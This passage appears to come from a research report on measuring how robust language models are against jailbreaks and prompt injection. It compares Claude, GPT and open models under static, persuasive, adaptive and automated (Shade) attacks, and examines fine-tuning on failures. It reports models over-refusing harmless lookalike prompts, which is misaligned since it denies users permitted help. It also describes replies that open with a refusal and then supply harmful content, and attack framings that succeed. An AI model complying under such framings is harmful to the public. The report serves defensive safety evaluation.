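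Judges' false alarms also distort these results, because they add up over many attempts. Biroli labelled 500 of the smaller Qwen model's responses by hand and estimated that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful. On the 20 most resistant prompts, the judge's flags were almost always wrong, and it flagged about 1.4% of all responses. When Biroli required two judges to agree, 39 of the 400 prompts produced no response judged harmful in 10,000 attempts each, compared with none under Granite Guardian alone. The exponent still rose under a stricter judge, so false alarms can't fully explain the rise.

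Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, measured a related problem: a judge may give different verdicts on the same attack. They ran four kinds of attack on five open-weight models and had the judge assess each attack ten times. Counting only the attacks it called harmful all ten times lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's answers. Their evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

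### One model before and after training

Biroli measured barriers for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version that has had only pretraining and an Instruct version that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The mean barrier was 0.72 for the base version and 4.40 for the Instruct version. The barriers also varied more in the Instruct version, with a standard deviation of 1.76 compared with 0.32 in the base version.

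The rise in the mean barrier is a large gain. A typical prompt succeeded on about half of all attempts against the base version and about 1.2% against the Instruct version. But the spread is also wider, so some prompts have barriers far below the mean. The next table converts the barriers to success rates for a typical prompt and for prompts two standard deviations to either side. If the barriers are normally distributed, about 2% of prompts have lower barriers than the first row and about 2% have higher barriers than the last.

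| Prompt's place in each model's range | Success per attempt, base | Success per attempt, Instruct | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 92% | 41% | 2.8 |
| Typical | 49% | 1.2% | 4.3 |
| Resistant | 26% | 0.04% | 6.9 |

Training helped at every level, but it helped most on the prompts the model resists best. Against the trained model, an attacker needs two or three attempts on average with one of the prompts it resists least, and more than 2,500 with one of those it resists best. Measuring in percentages could have produced this pattern by itself, as the doctor's note example showed for item response theory. But the gap remains in log-odds, where the model improved less than half as much on the prompts it resists least as on those it resists best. This is some of the most direct support for the view that gains fall mainly on easy inputs.

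Biroli used the same amount of noise on both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which makes them easier to compare than models attacked at different strengths. Biroli generally chose the amount separately for each model. The tests did differ in size. The base version was tested on 100 prompts, with 40 noisy versions of each and 20 responses to every version, while the Instruct version was tested on 400 prompts, with 100 noisy versions of each and 300 responses to every version. The smaller test makes the base figures less precise, but Biroli's error estimates are far too small to account for the difference in spread.

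A more serious objection is that the spread depends on the strength of the attack and on the judge, as well as on the model. When Biroli roughly tripled the noise on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its spread fell from 1.60 to 0.55. On the same responses, the spread was 0.55 with Granite Guardian as the judge and 1.16 with a stricter judge. Only Granite Guardian judged the base version of the 7B model, and it is wrong so often that it may have misjudged the two versions differently.

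The Instruct version's training also covered much more than safety, so some of the change may come from learning to hold a conversation. The table compares the two models on their own weakest prompts, which may differ between them.

Training doesn't always produce a wide spread, either. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it had a spread of 0.69, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one of 1.89. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a lower mean barrier than the 7B model, so a typical prompt worked on it more often, about 4.6% of the time. But because its spread was only 0.55, even a prompt it was weakly defended against succeeded on only about 14% of attempts, compared with 41% for the larger model. These models faced different amounts of noise, so they can't be ranked, but the results do show that a higher average barrier doesn't guarantee better protection at a model's weak points.

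According to Biroli, a wider spread of barriers makes a model weaker against a casual attacker but stronger against a persistent one. For example, if two models have the same mean barrier of 4.40 but spreads of 0.5 and 1.76, the first attempt succeeds on about 1.4% of prompts for the narrow-spread model and 5% for the wide-spread one. After 1,000 attempts, only about 0.1% of prompts have resisted every attempt on the narrow-spread model, compared with 7% on the wide-spread one. Biroli suggests that a defender might accept a few weak prompts in exchange for some very high barriers.

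That trade-off could be a good one if the highest barriers protect the most dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons, but nothing in Biroli's model implies that they do. If barrier heights are random, an attacker who would be satisfied with any of several harmful answers can use the prompts with low barriers.

### The worst request in a hundred thousand

Power laws for repeated attempts mostly describe resistant prompts, because those determine the results after thousands of tries. The hard cases are the few requests at the other end of the distribution, which have unusually high success rates. A developer may never see one during testing, because tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while a popular model receives billions.

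In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict how bad the worst of these requests would be. They measured the probability that each request in a test would draw a particular harmful output, even when that probability was tiny, and tracked how the highest probability grew as they included more requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, they found that −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law in *n*. They made the forecast by fitting a straight line through the ten highest values on suitable scales.

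Suppose one request in 100 has a success rate of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a success rate of at least one in 10,000. In base 10, −log *Q* falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third each time *n* grows tenfold, and the next two values are 2.7 and 1.8. The developer should expect the worst request in 10,000 to succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests with one response to each would almost certainly have found none that succeeded.

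Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to predict how often the worst of 90,000 would work, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 requests, 72% were that close. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a developer can still tell from such a forecast whether to expect a rare failure or a request that works reliably.

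Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful text, which the researchers could calculate without generating any responses. This probability excludes answers that give the same content in different words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full responses and looked for a key term anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

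A large number of requests can be dangerous together even if none of them is a hard case. If a model receives a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk in their data was sometimes high even though no single request was likely to draw a harmful answer. Removing that kind of risk requires lowering the chance of a harmful answer across all requests, not just fixing the worst ones.

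The method could also help show whether safety training improves behavior on the hard cases, although Jones and colleagues tested forecasts, not the effects of training. A developer could use the same requests before and after training and compare the two lines for the worst requests. If the average success rate fell but the line did not, the gains would not extend to the hard cases. If the line also fell, the gains would extend to hard cases, including some too rare to appear in the test.

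Such a forecast is not fully reliable. The largest sets of requests were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a real deployment may be a million times larger. The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling those in the test, but Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may change their requests in response to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

### Attackers who learn

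All of these methods treat attempts as independent draws, like repeated rolls of the same dice. An adaptive attacker learns from the model's replies, so the success probability changes from one attempt to the next, and the formula becomes

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_N).

Suppose the employee's first attempt to get the forged doctor's note has a 0.1% chance of success. If the employee learns nothing, they need 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt is 1.05 times as likely to succeed as the one before, they need about 73. A forecast based on the first few attempts would overestimate the number needed almost tenfold, and by more for longer attacks.

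In Jain and colleagues' memory experiment, attackers succeeded only when they could see their earlier attempts. A developer who tested only attackers without memory might conclude that success takes hundreds of attempts. Biroli accordingly limits the barrier model to attacks that do not improve step by step.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort when some attacks need much more computing power than others. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares the computing power used by four types of attack, including random sampling and methods in which the attacker refines its own prompts. Attacks that work by writing prompts were more efficient than those that use mathematical optimisation. The results followed a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off as computing power increases.

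An ASR@N curve from independent attempts is closer to a lower limit on what a capable attacker can achieve with the same number of tries. It can still show whether a fixed kind of attack takes more attempts to succeed after training, and for which prompts. But even if success takes ten times as many independent attempts, the increase may not be as large for an attacker who learns from earlier failures.

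## How successive frontier models do on easy and hard tests

Biroli could compare one small model before and after training because its developer had released both versions. Frontier developers usually release only the finished model, so outsiders have to compare each model with the one before it. That comparison is fair only if both models are tested with the same prompts, attackers, graders and external safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests in a coding test. In September, after updating the test, it reported 83.6% for the same model, a drop larger than the difference between any two of the four Claude models in the July results.

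### Three Claude models under the same attacks

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used mostly the same protocol to test three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, the more capable Fable 5, and its successor, Fable 5.1. The tests used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. An automatic scorer flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies graded every flagged reply. A reply counted as harmful only if at least four judges agreed.

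The static attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as encodings and stock role-play. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrote the request once, with a persuasive framing and no feedback. In adaptive search, it tried several rewrites and built on the promising ones for up to three rounds.

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
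| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The static row includes six attempts per request, while the other rows include one run per request. If we count requests instead of attempts, static attacks succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests (1.0%) for Opus 4.8 and at most 17 (0.2%) for Fable 5. Adaptive search still succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5.

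Measured in log-odds, Fable 5 seems to have improved least over Opus 4.8 against adaptive search, the strongest attack. The gain was about 0.6 for adaptive search, 1.6 for static attacks and 2.0 for persuasion. These figures are rough, because each rate averages over thousands of different requests. In percentage points, the attack success rate fell more for adaptive search (3.5) than for static attacks (0.13).

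Fable 5.1 then lost most of that improvement. Persuasion worked on it 18 times as often as on Fable 5, and adaptive search worked on it slightly more often than on Opus 4.8. With persuasion and search combined, attacks succeeded on 2.72% of attempts for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree, but the order of the other two depended on that number. Opus 4.8's rate was slightly higher than Fable 5.1's when one judge's vote was enough (10.39% to 9.91%), while Fable 5.1's was three times as high when all five had to agree (4.11% to 1.37%).

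Franco also read a small random sample of the persuasion replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted, so a grader that checked only the opening words would have passed them.

The three models were weak on different kinds of requests. Attacks seeking help with developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1's worst subcategory was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5 was the strongest model overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A hard test built from Opus 4.8's failures would therefore have contained many requests about exploits and ransomware, and Fable 5.1 would have done very well on it.

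### What the empty replies hide

Fable 5 often returned nothing. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the persuasion and search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4%, and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only attempts that got a reply.

| Attack success rate among non-empty replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
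| Adaptive search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappears under adaptive search. Franco concludes that the lead came mostly from how often Fable 5 declined to engage, and that once it engaged, it was about as easy to break as Opus 4.8.

The recalculation is flawed because it counts written refusals as replies but drops silent ones from the denominator. Suppose two models each write the forged doctor's note for 5 of 100 requests. The first explains its refusal in the remaining 95 cases, while the second explains 45 refusals and returns nothing 50 times. Their rates among non-empty replies are 5% and 10%, even though they wrote the same number of notes.

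Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 seem to refuse in these different ways. In tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%, although their safety scores were nearly identical. Opus 4.8 tended to explain what was wrong with the request.

Many of the blanks may come from classifiers rather than training. Anthropic releases the Fable models to the public with classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Franco attacked the models through a public interface. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the testing firm Vals AI's questions in those two fields. In Franco's cybersecurity category, adaptive search succeeded on 11.4% of requests against Opus 4.8, but only 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. Classifiers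 could account for much of that difference.

If they do, leaving out the blanks brings the comparison closer to what training achieved. But each model's blanks fall on different requests, so the three rates in the last row describe three different sets of prompts. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that all three models replied to. A blank is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, so the first table gives the better estimate of an attacker's chance of getting harmful output.

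The difference in persuasion is much harder to attribute to blank responses, because Fable 5.1's rate is 18 times Fable 5's with them included and 14 times with them excluded.

### A new attacker for the newest model

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 some months later. By then a newer, stronger version of Alibaba's Qwen was available, so Franco used it as the attacking model in place of the older version. Fable 5.1's higher rates could therefore come from a weaker defence, a better attacker or both.

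Franco gives three reasons to think that the difference between the attackers doesn't fully explain the results. First, a better attacker should raise success rates by similar amounts for all kinds of attack, but the rate for persuasion rose far more than the rate for search. Second, a better attacker should not make any category safer, yet the success rate of adaptive search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Third, the two attackers are of similar size and origin.

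The argument from similar amounts is weak. One-shot persuasion depends on a single well-written prompt, so a better writer could help it a lot, while repeated attempts in a search can make up for a mediocre writer. The automatic scorer that guides the search also changed. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the replies it flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5, so the new scorer may have flagged only clear cases and missed more of the others. If so, search against Fable 5.1 may have worked more often than the table shows.

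Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5. The better evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own reviewers, who did not use Franco's attacker. They compared Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, with its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. One-shot persuasion also relies on such framings. The 18-fold difference is not a reliable measure of how much easier Fable 5.1 is to persuade. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle that question, but Franco has not done so.

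### Harder refusal tests that were not much harder

By February 2026, Claude models were scoring nearly perfectly on Anthropic's standard refusal test, so the company built an experimental harder version. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, made many of the harmful ones less explicit about their purpose, and added elaborate justifications or academic framing to the harmless ones. Anthropic reported both tests in its system card for Opus 4.6. The harder test was only in English, so the fairest comparison is with the English part of the standard test.

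| Harmless responses to harmful requests | Standard, seven languages | Standard, English only | Harder, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |

Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the harder prompts than on the standard ones in English, and no model scored more than 0.4 points lower. Anthropic takes the results as a sign that its models are robust when users hide their intent. The results also show that hiding the intent in a single message produced few prompts that were hard for these models. A rate of 99.18% on 70,000 prompts leaves roughly 570 failures, and a test made from prompts like those would measure performance on hard cases much better than the whole set does.

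Adding justifications to harmless prompts made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of the standard harmless requests and 8.50% of the harder ones, because it tended to treat a long explanation as a sign of deceit. Opus 4.5 refused 0.83% of both sets. Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% of the standard set and 0.04% of the harder one, so its improvement over Opus 4.5 was small on the standard set and about twentyfold on the harder one. Part of this gap comes from what the tests contain, since the standard set includes more languages and a category on explosives in which Opus 4.6 was especially cautious.

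Later models have done worse on harmful requests. The scores in this table come from two system cards and are for the standard test without a system prompt. Both cards give the same scores for Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on both measures, so the test seems to have changed very little from one card to the next.

| Model | Harmful requests not answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
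| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% |

Fable 5.1's failure rate is about twice that of Opus 4.8. The three newer models also refuse fewer harmless requests, which suggests that part of the change is a looser standard rather than a loss of judgement. A looser standard can't explain the rise in failures from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 already refused almost no harmless requests. With the consumer website's system prompt, the two Fable models give harmless responses at almost the same rate (99.54% and 99.53%). The regression appears when the model runs without a system prompt, as it does in a business's product if the business adds no instructions.

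Long conversations are harder for these models than single messages. In Anthropic's July results for child safety, all five models gave harmless responses to at least 99.95% of single harmful requests. When a simulated user built up to the harmful goal over several turns, the share of conversations in which they behaved appropriately throughout ranged from 86% for Opus 5 to 89% for Opus 4.8, a difference within the margins of error. The pattern was the same for election integrity, where both Opus models scored 100% on single requests, but Opus 5 scored 91% on conversations and Opus 4.8 scored 90%. Scores on single requests are too close to 100% to measure progress, and the conversation scores show no clear progress between these two models.

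Progress was clearer when the model could act on a computer. On 112 malicious tasks, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%, with the largest gains on tasks such as compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Fable 5.1 later scored 85.7% on the same tasks, the same as Mythos 5, so Anthropic's more capable line did not improve as the Opus line had.

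### Prompt injection at one attempt and at fifteen

Anthropic has had to replace its prompt-injection tests even more often. In a computer-use test in February 2026, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both withstood every attack from the existing automated attacker when they reasoned before acting. A stronger attacker, then supplied by the security company Gray Swan, succeeded on 28.0% of first attempts against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6. With 200 attempts, it succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios against each model.

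Anthropic's three comparisons of the same two models gave a tie at zero, an improvement and another tie. Opus 4.6 seems more robust because it resisted more first attempts, but an attacker who kept trying would have succeeded in just as many scenarios. The test was also small. Anthropic's later cards describe 14 computer-use scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so a different result in one scenario would have changed the score by about 7 points.

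Claude models had scored near the maximum on Gray Swan's older benchmark, ART, for several releases, and Anthropic retired it in favour of one with more realistic scenarios. To build the replacement, Gray Swan collected attacks from a public competition and kept 1,130 that worked across many models. Anthropic reports how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The last column shows what that rate would be if every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success as the first.

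| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if equally likely and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

For Opus 5, the predicted rate for fifteen attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, but the measured rate is 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, because even a true rate of 0.15% for one attempt would give a prediction of 2.2%.

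The more likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for repeated jailbreaks. The benchmark had 28 scenarios. If 5.6% of attacks succeeded in one scenario and none succeeded in the other 27, the average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for fifteen, close to the measured figures. Many other uneven patterns would also fit. In this example, an attacker who knew which scenario was weak would succeed within fifteen attempts more than half the time. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failures are probably concentrated too.

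The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 persisted as attempts increased. The success rate fell by 60% at one attempt and by 64% at fifteen. OpenAI's models barely changed between generations; the rate at fifteen attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

By September, Gray Swan had refreshed the benchmark with newer attacks and more scenarios. Opus 5's rate at fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model had not changed. On the new version, Anthropic reported these results:

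| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The September test included fallback, which lets an older model such as Opus 4.8 answer when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request to a newer model. Fallback made little difference to Fable 5.1's score. Attacks succeeded on 0.07% of the runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and 0.06% of those that fell back. Fable 5's rate on runs it handled itself was 1.43%. Fable 5.1 was thus much better than Fable 5 at ignoring hostile instructions in the material it read, even though it was worse at refusing a persuasive user. However, the attacks were static, and Gray Swan had collected them from a competition against other models.

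### The same scenarios with a better attacker

Gray Swan also builds an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains against earlier Claude models and then runs on newer models in the same test scenarios. Shade gets 200 attempts at each coding scenario. In July, Anthropic found that Shade succeeded on 7.03% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, with reasoning on and no external safeguards for either model. The number of coding scenarios with at least one success fell from 23 of 40 to 13. Both measures fell sharply in the computer-use scenarios, from 7.14% of attempts to 0.54% and from 7 of 14 scenarios to 1.

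Those gains are large, and they held when attackers had 200 attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. In September, Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, this time with fallback. The results below leave out the optional probes that look for prompt injections.

| Model | Attempts, older attacker | Attempts, stronger attacker | Scenarios broken, older attacker | Scenarios broken, stronger attacker |
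|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 | 38 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 | 36 |

Opus 5 looked about three and a half times as robust as either Fable model against the older attacker, but it had the worst result of the four models against the stronger attacker.

Fallback makes the table hard to interpret. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5, but none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1's scores mostly measure Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in its row came through fallback, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the stronger test. But a classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so those 2,826 may have included few of the best attacks.

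With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8, and the overall attack success rate was 56.87%. That gives an estimated success rate of about 89% against Opus 4.8. For the older attacker, the same method gives a plausible 9.77% on fallback requests, compared with the 7.03% Anthropic measured directly in July.

Little of Opus 5's July advantage over Opus 4.8 seems to have carried over to this attacker. The July drop in attack success rate, from 7.03% to 0.56%, is about 2.6 in log-odds. An equal drop from 89% would have left the rate at about 38%, but it was 90.93%. Some of Opus 5's failures came through fallback, and Anthropic doesn't give the share for this attacker. If it was 57% again, attacks on Opus 5 itself must have succeeded at least 79% of the time, even if every attack on the fallback model succeeded.

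Sonnet 5 kept more of its resistance, although it is not Anthropic's most capable model. Four in five attempts still failed, but the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that is much easier for the attacker than real life, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it faced. A criminal would not normally have a copy of the victim's coding project to practise on. That is a fair objection to using 90.93% as an estimate of real risk, but it applies equally to the July figures, because the attacker had the same advantage then.

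### OpenAI's test built from failures

OpenAI replaced its saturated refusal tests with the Production Benchmarks, which draw on cases that its existing models handled badly. Anthropic tried to make its prompts look less harmful, but its models still passed more than 98% of the time. Selecting cases by how models behaved, as OpenAI did, is closer to the definition of a hard case and guarantees that older models have room to improve. It also favours any new model in the comparison, since an older model may have failed some of the prompts only by chance.

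OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The gains extend to cases where the danger lies in the context rather than in an explicit request, and to agents asked to commit fraud or plan violence. OpenAI also found Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection.

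The overview gives no figures for any of these gains. Figures are available for OpenAI's static cyber jailbreak tests, where the large gain came only with Astra. Gray Swan's flat results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with this. In SecureBio's biology test, however, Astra refused more requests but also allowed a smaller share of harmless ones. At least in biology, this is a trade-off rather than a Pareto improvement, although the external safeguards may be responsible.

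### Gains that hold and gains that reverse

Resistance to static attacks has held up best. Fixed disguises now work on very few requests, and each new Claude model since Opus 4.8 has done better than its predecessor on Gray Swan's collected injections. Those gains hold when the attacker gets fifteen attempts instead of one, so they extend beyond inputs that the model would almost always have handled anyway.

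The models are much less secure against an improved attacker. Opus 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 in coding probably shrank to very little when Gray Swan retrained Shade, which fits the sceptical reading and is what we would expect if training had taught Opus 5 to resist particular kinds of attack. Sonnet 5 is a partial exception, because the stronger attacker succeeded far less often against it than against the other models. At least some of Sonnet 5's resistance therefore extended to attacks that the older test did not contain.

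The clearest reversals are in refusing harmful requests. Fable 5.1 does worse than Fable 5 on Anthropic's plain single-message requests, which are an easy test, so the losses are not confined to hard cases. It also does worse on persuasive requests, though the attacker changed between the two models' tests, which makes that comparison less certain. However, adaptive search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 on child-safety requests. Shade's success rate in computer-use scenarios also fell, from 2.50% of attempts for Fable 5 to 0.07% for Fable 5.1, with fallback involved in only a tenth of requests. A new model can evidently improve on one kind of hard case and get worse on another, and an average over both would show little change.

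## Whether training on hard cases improves judgement or only adds refusals

A developer who knows which prompts a model fails on can train the model on them. If the model then fails less often, it may have got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of both. Suppose an employee hides a request for a forged doctor's note inside a short story. After training on prompts like this, a model with better judgement would refuse to write the note but would still help a novelist with a scene set in a clinic. A model that had only become more cautious would refuse both.

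These two models would have the same attack success rate (ASR). To tell them apart, researchers also have to test them on harmless prompts that look like attacks.

### Fine-tuning a model on its own failures

Gupta and colleagues ran both tests. They had already measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded harmfully to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, using 64 responses per prompt. For training, they kept the 2,388 prompts that had drawn both harmful and safe responses. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses, picked at random, so no human or stronger model had to write the answers.

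Gupta and colleagues then trained several copies of the model. One was trained on the hardest half of the prompts, all with a harmful rate of at least 9%, and another on a random half. A control copy was trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts to measure the effect of fine-tuning itself. For two more copies, they alternated the harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, which have the role-play or hypothetical framing of a jailbreak but contain an innocent request. They paired each lookalike with a response in which the model had helped.

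The table shows results on prompts that Gupta and colleagues kept out of training. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful WildJailbreak requests that got a harmful response on a single try.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | ASR | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
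| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest half removed about four fifths of the failures, and many of these were probably hard cases. Gupta and colleagues had the model choose its most likely next token every time, so a prompt that draws a harmful response in only 3 of 64 random tries would usually pass. The 11.5% of prompts that failed before training were therefore mostly ones on which the model failed often. In the original sample of 5,000, about 9% of prompts had a harmful response rate of 40% or more, and about 16% had a rate of 20% or more. Hard cases can evidently improve when a developer trains on them.

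But the trained model also refused five out of six harmless lookalikes and nearly a third of plain harmless prompts. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain this, since the control copy's refusal rate on lookalikes was only 10 percentage points higher than the original model's, while the rate for the copy trained on the hardest half was 61 points higher. This is probably because the training data contained hundreds of jailbreak-style prompts and never showed the model helping with one.

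Gupta and colleagues dropped from the training data the five prompts that had drawn a harmful response every time, because there was no safe response to pair them with. They dropped eight when they repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A prompt that draws a harmful response 99% of the time has about an even chance of being dropped this way. Very hard prompts were still well represented, since 115 of the 2,388 had harmful rates of 80% or more, but the method cannot train on a request that the model never handles safely. For such requests, Gupta and colleagues suggest having a stronger model write the safe response and the target model rephrase it.

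### Separating judgement from caution

In hearing tests, psychologists distinguish how well a person detects a faint tone from how readily that person says "yes". A similar calculation for refusals subtracts the log-odds that a model refuses a harmless lookalike from the log-odds that it responds safely to a harmful prompt. If training only makes the model readier to refuse, both numbers should rise by about the same amount and the difference should barely change, whereas better judgement would make the difference larger.

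The untrained 8B model has a safe rate of 88.5% (2.0 in log-odds) and a refusal rate of 22.4% (−1.2 in log-odds), a difference of about 3.3. After training on the hardest half, the log-odds are 3.8 for the safe rate and 1.6 for the refusal rate, and the difference falls to 2.2.

| Training | Separation, 8B model | Separation, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Control | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Hardest half | 2.2 | 2.3 |
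| Random half | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Random half and lookalikes | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Training on harmful prompts alone made both models worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. Adding the lookalikes to the training reversed all or most of this decline in the 8B model and less of it in the 3B model, but neither model ended up clearly better than it started. Control training with no harmful prompts still changed the result by about half a unit, so smaller differences mean little. The measure is also imperfect because a safe response to a harmful prompt is not always a refusal.

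The mixed training did less well on a second set of jailbreaks, WildGuardMix. Gupta and colleagues write that their mixed models stayed well below the original models' ASR on all three safety tests, but the 8B model's ASR on WildGuardMix was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with lookalikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half with lookalikes. This last model also refused nearly twice as many of WildGuardMix's harmless lookalikes as the original did.

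How much the extra refusals matter depends on who sends such prompts. Suppose 1,000 people send the 8B model prompts written like jailbreaks, and 900 of them are novelists and game players with innocent requests. Training on the hardest half would prevent about 9 harmful responses and cause about 550 extra refusals, or 59 for each harmful response prevented. Adding the lookalikes lowers that ratio to 37, and using the random half with lookalikes lowers it to 19. A developer might accept 59 extra refusals to prevent one response that helps with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent one that helps forge a doctor's note.

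### Why the hardest half was not simply better

Without lookalikes, Gupta and colleagues got similar results from the hardest half of the prompts and a random half. On the 3B model, the ASR fell from 20.1% to 1.1% with the hardest half and to 0.9% with the random half. Both results are so close to zero that any benefit from a better choice of prompts would be hard to detect.

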